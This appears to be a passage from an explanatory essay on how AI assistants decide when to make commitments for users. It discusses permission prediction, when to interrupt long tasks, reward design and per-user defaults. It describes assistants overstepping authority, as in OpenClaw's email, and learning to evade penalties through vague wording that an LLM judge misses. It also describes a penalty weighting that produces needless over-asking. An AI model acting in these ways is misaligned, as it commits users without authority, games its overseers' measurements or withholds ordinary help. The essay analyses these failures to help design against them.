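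Developers and users still have good reason to write precise rules where they can, since models follow them almost perfectly when the prompt contains the rule and the relevant facts. Training matters more for requests like "deal with my email", where nobody has written a rule.

### Predicting a user's permissions

An assistant could also learn from a user's earlier answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and to decide what it could share in scenarios about topics such as health, finance and entertainment. Participants often allowed too much or too little, but their choices were fairly consistent within similar situations and often resembled other people's,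 which made them predictable.

The prediction combines two methods. With in-context learning, a language model receives the user's earlier decisions in its prompt and infers how she would decide a new case. It needs no retraining to handle an unfamiliar kind of data. With collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, the system finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to predict decisions missing from the user's own history.

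The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8 points, to about 78%. Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. Together with the 85.1% accuracy, these figures imply that one answer made up about 70% of participants' decisions, so always predicting that answer would have done about as well as the model without history. If the common answer was "share", then in every 100 decisions the model would have made about 5 disclosures the user didn't want and about 10 unnecessary refusals.

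The system could also decide only the cases in which it was most confident. This raised accuracy to 94.4%, but Wu and colleagues say they had to "compromise on making predictions for 74.1% of the data". Read literally, this means the system would answer about 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of those wrong and pass 74 to the user. If 74.1% is instead the share it still decided, it would answer about 74, get about four wrong and pass on 26. The difference matters a lot, because an assistant that passes about three quarters of requests to its user saves them little effort.

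Wu and colleagues studied only access to data, and they note that actions need separate treatment. Dana would probably give the same answer every month about whether a pharmacy may see her date of birth, but whether she wants dinner with the Lees depends on how tired she is, who else is coming and what she did last week. Collaborative filtering also relies on the choices of people like Dana, and those choices can't authorise anything on her behalf.

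### When to interrupt a long task

Many commitments come partway through a longer job, such as planning a trip. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best moments to ask the user whether the work so far is right. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When something had gone wrong, participants usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning, found and corrected the error, and had the agent redo the work from there.

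The model that Zhou and colleagues built from this pattern places checks so as to minimise the total time a task is expected to take. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has *n* steps of *t* minutes each, and each step has a probability *q* of going wrong. The user checks every *k* steps, which takes *c* minutes. If she finds an error, she spends *d* minutes diagnosing and correcting it, and the agent repeats everything since the last check without further mistakes. The expected time is:

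(n/k) · [kt + c + (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)(d + kt)]

With 12 steps of one minute each, a one-minute check and a two-minute correction, the results are:

| When the user checks | Expected time with a 10% chance of error per step | Expected time with a 1% chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 27.6 minutes | 24.4 minutes |
| After every fourth step | 21.2 minutes | 15.7 minutes |
| Only at the end | 23.0 minutes | 14.6 minutes |

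To test the full model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes in three kinds of task, using both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The schedule reduced the time taken by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred it. But its advantage depends on how often agents make mistakes. In the simplified version of the model, checking only at the end is fastest when errors are rare. Zhou and colleagues cite accuracy of only about 30% on tasks with many steps, and current agents do much better.

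That would be a bad schedule for commitments. Suppose the seventh step is an email booking a restaurant. If the user checks after every fourth step and each step has a 10% chance of error, there is a 27% chance of an error in steps five to seven by the time the email goes out. With a 1% chance of error per step and a single check at the end, the chance of an error in the first seven steps is still about 7%. The assistant can repeat those steps, but the restaurant has already reserved the table. An assistant should therefore check with the user immediately before any step that makes a commitment the user hasn't authorised, and use a timing model only to decide where else to interrupt.

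### A reward for commitments

Developers can also train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many simulated tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The difficulty is in deciding what to score. Oh and colleagues propose judging assistants that act on their own initiative by a weighted sum of how useful their work is, how well they time it and how far the user trusts them. For commitments, a developer could use:

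R = 10T − 10U − 2Q − 0.25H

T is 1 if the assistant achieves what the principal wanted and 0 if it doesn't. U is the number of unauthorised commitments, Q is the number of unnecessary questions, and H is the third party's loss in pounds.

In the earlier example of Mrs Lee's fish, she loses £40 if the assistant says yes and the principal doesn't honour it, and £6 if she has to wait for a yes. Either the principal wanted the assistant to accept, or the principal had not agreed to the dinner and is away on Thursday.

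| What the assistant does | Reward if she wanted it to accept | Reward if she had not agreed and is away |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 10 | −20 |
| Asks first | 6.5 | 10 |

The assistant doesn't know which situation it is in, so it learns from training what tends to score well after a given instruction. Suppose one set of training tasks uses the instruction "Say yes to the Lees if I'm free on Thursday". The calendar is always empty, but in 2% of these tasks the principal has forgotten to enter a trip. Accepting scores 9.4 on average (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20) and asking scores 6.6, so the assistant learns to accept. Another set uses "Sort out Thursday with the Lees", and only 60% of these principals wanted the assistant to accept. Accepting scores −2.0 on average and asking scores 7.9, so the assistant learns to ask. With these scores, it should accept only when the principal is more than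 about 90% likely to want it to. This is a form of the expected-cost rule from Electric Elves.

A single bad weight can undo this:

| Weights | "Say yes if I'm free" | "Sort out Thursday" | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Accept 9.4, ask 6.6 | Accept −2.0, ask 7.9 | To ask only when the instruction is vague |
| An unnecessary question costs 20 instead of 2 | Accept 9.4, ask −11.1 | Accept −2.0, ask −2.9 | Never to ask |
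| An unauthorised commitment costs 200 instead of 10 | Accept 5.6, ask 6.6 | Accept −78.0, ask 7.9 | Always to ask |

A developer might make the last mistake after a widely reported incident. A strict ban on unauthorised commitments can produce an assistant that checks even the clearest instruction, because the forgotten trip is counted as a lack of authority. Under agency law, an assistant with that instruction and an empty calendar could reasonably believe it had permission. If U depends on what the instruction reasonably meant instead of how things turned out, accepting scores 9.6 under the clear instruction even when the penalty is 200, and the Lees' wasted fish still counts under H.

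The developer also needs a reliable way to measure each term, and a language model acting as judge may not be enough. When Oh and colleagues used one to rate trust in 23 combinations of models and supporting software, its ratings mostly followed the quality of the work and changed little when the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Training on such ratings could reward an assistant for doing good work while overstepping, which is what the students complained about in OpenClaw's email.

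An assistant might also learn to avoid penalties by being vague. If it writes "Thursday sounds lovely!", a judge may find no commitment, but Mrs Lee may take it as a yes and buy the fish. U should therefore count any message that a reader in her position would take as a yes.

These weights also make completing the task worth the same as £40 of the Lees' money. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number as its reward, so some trade-off of this kind is hard to avoid. But software can block acts the principal has clearly forbidden, whatever the model has learned, so the reward only has to shape the model's behaviour where the instruction is unclear.

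### One default or a default for each user

People differ in how much they want an assistant to do. Oh and colleagues built a test with ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and three versions of the user. These users differ in whether they want the agent to only prepare the work for a given task, suggest it for approval, or carry it out, so no single default would suit all three. More capable agents were not much better at matching the user's wishes, and the correlation between how well they did this and the quality of their work was only 0.34.

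Wu and colleagues' results also support adjusting to the user, since a handful of earlier decisions improved the predictions considerably. But a new user has no history, so an assistant needs a sensible default to start with. A shared default also helps third parties. Mrs Lee can't see Dana's settings, and she can rely on a yes more safely if assistants generally don't accept invitations without authority.

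It is probably best to train one cautious default into the model and keep each user's exceptions in a separate record. Dana can read a line such as "accept dinners with the Lees when I'm free" and delete it if she quarrels with them. If the developer had trained that preference into the model, Dana would have no easy way to find or remove it.

However, inferring those exceptions from past approvals is risky. Many approvals are careless, as the trials of permission prompts showed, and even a careful one covers only one act on one occasion. A model may predict very accurately which button Dana will press without having learned what she wants.

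Suppose the assistant starts with no idea how often Dana wants to accept the Lees' invitations, and she has approved all eight so far. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that she wants to accept the next one. It adds one to the number of approvals and two to the number of cases, which gives 9 in 10. Under the reward above, that is just enough for the assistant to accept without asking. But if she would have refused two of the eight had she read them properly, the estimate should be 7 in 10, and the assistant should still ask. Once it stops asking, it no longer receives the refusals that would correct its estimate.

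Past approvals still matter, and a human assistant would be foolish to ignore eight in a row. But OpenAI sensibly lets a user's history change only minor defaults, such as the assistant's tone, and requires her explicit approval to widen an agreed scope.

The assistant can use its prediction to ask for that approval. After the eighth dinner, it might write: "You've said yes to the Lees every time. Shall I accept for you when you're free, until the end of March?" If Dana agrees, she has given standing authority with a limit and an expiry date, and the assistant no longer has to guess. It needs less evidence to become more cautious. If she has turned down two invitations from a colleague, the assistant can start asking her about his invitations without getting permission to do so, because an unnecessary question takes her a few seconds and makes him wait only a little longer.
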